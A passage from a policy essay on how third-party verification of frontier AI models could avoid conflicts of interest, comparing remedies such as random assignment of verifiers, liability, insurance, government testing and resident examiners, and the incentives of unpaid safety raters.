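Repeat measurements are also harder to apply to AI models. A second team can put a probe in a chimney and compare its reading with the first. With an AI model, a second team could repeat an attempt to break the safeguards, or check that the required tests took place before a release. It could not measure again how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, because the first team could not measure that either. Backchecks would therefore make verifiers more honest about tests and records than about their overall judgements. The Gujarat regulator could also act on bad audits,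 so an honest report was a real threat to a factory.

### Ways to remove or reduce the conflict

| Remedy | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The regulator, by lot | Developer or common fund | Few bodies are qualified |
| Common fund | Developer or regulator | All developers, through a levy | Does not help much if developers still choose |
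| Liability for verifiers | Developer | Developer | A verifier could not pay for a catastrophe |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | An insurer's losses stop at the policy limit |
| Public audit body | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Shortage of experts; political pressure |
| Resident government examiners | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | The same, and examiners may grow too close to the company |

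Assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund work best together. If developers could choose their verifiers, lenient ones would get more work even if the fund paid the fees. A developer that paid a randomly assigned verifier could bargain with it over the fee or over extra consulting work. The regulator would need enough qualified verifiers to draw from, though, and few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks. The regulator could hold a separate draw for each subject among bodies with the right expertise. It would also need strict security rules, because developers would have to show their secrets to organisations they had not chosen.

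Langenbucher argues that legislators should not copy strict liability from proposals for financial markets and apply it to AI verifiers. Under strict liability, a verifier would have to pay for every harm it failed to prevent, even if it made no mistake. In theory this would make verifiers very careful, but it might also punish them for failing to find dangers that nobody knew how to test for. AI verifiers also do not yet have settled rules, like those for accountants, against which a court could judge their work. Langenbucher prefers to control who may become a verifier, with accreditation and independence rules like those the EU applies to bodies that certify products. The client would also have an internal committee to deal with the verifier, like a company board's audit committee.

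AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a danger has to pay the resulting claims, while a verifier that makes the same mistake has already collected its fee. But the insurer's incentive to judge risk accurately is weak for the largest harms, where claims would exceed the policy's limit.

**Public testing** removes the commercial motive. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine them, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the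 model. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace such reviews.

Government agencies lack capacity too. In his June 2026 essay *What Should Be Done*, Ball wrote that he knew of nobody in the Trump administration with experience of frontier AI. Officials had dismissed a new head of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation within days of hiring him, and the centre's staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work for much of a security crisis. This is a serious objection to public testing, but also to Ball's own scheme, because a government without experts could not tell a good private verifier from a lenient one and would have little basis for granting or revoking licences.

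**Resident examiners** would be government employees who work inside the company. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal published in November, takes the idea from the supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants. Federal agencies would first have six months to publish hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards for each level. Examiners with full access to facilities and models would then check the safeguards while the company was still building the model. Their work would cover national security and leave business decisions to the company.

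These examiners would see more than a yearly auditor, and a company could not dismiss them for an unfavourable report. But they would depend on its staff for explanations every day, and some might hope to work there later. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, partly addresses this problem in a scenario about an imaginary developer, where a federal team separate from the resident examiners arrives to test each new model. The testers specialise in one kind of risk and examine it at every developer, so they are less attached to any one company and can compare them all.

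In its policy framework of August 2026, ARI proposes that government examiners start the work and that accredited private verifiers assist them only once the market is robust enough to resist capture. This order makes sense, because officials who have examined developers themselves would be better able to supervise private verifiers later. But little would happen until the government has hired and trained the examiners.

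Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. It includes independent evaluators inside companies and safety tests that would let the government block an unsafe model, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. If the evaluators were lenient, the government could still stop a release, provided its own tests found the problem.

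### Paid verifiers and unpaid raters

A verifier paid by the companies it assesses has a reason to be lenient, because it would soon have no clients if it failed them all. Raters such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute take no fees for their grades, so a developer cannot reduce their income by complaining about a poor one. Their donors may instead bias them towards harshness, since people who fund a rater because they fear catastrophic AI might lose interest if it gave every company an A. Good grades from raters and failures from paid verifiers are therefore more convincing than harsh grades from raters and favourable certificates from paid verifiers, which both deserve some suspicion.

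Evaluators that need access depend partly on developers. METR takes no fees from developers, so losing access would not bankrupt it, but it would end the work for which METR is best known. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) makes the related point that outside researchers and auditors need data and computing power that private companies largely control. Refusing fees therefore removes only one way a company can put pressure on an evaluator.

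A legal right of access would help with this more than a change in who pays. The FRONTIER Act would let IVOs see unredacted material, and a developer required to hire one could not avoid scrutiny by refusing every evaluator. The developer could still look for a more agreeable IVO, so the bill would also need rules on selection and payment.

Some of the unpaid bodies want the government to take over part of their role. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI signed a letter asking the US Senate for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory, independent audits (ARI, 2026). FAR.AI charges for some of its testing and could gain work from such a law. The Future of Life Institute has less to gain financially, since compulsory audits might make its grades less important.
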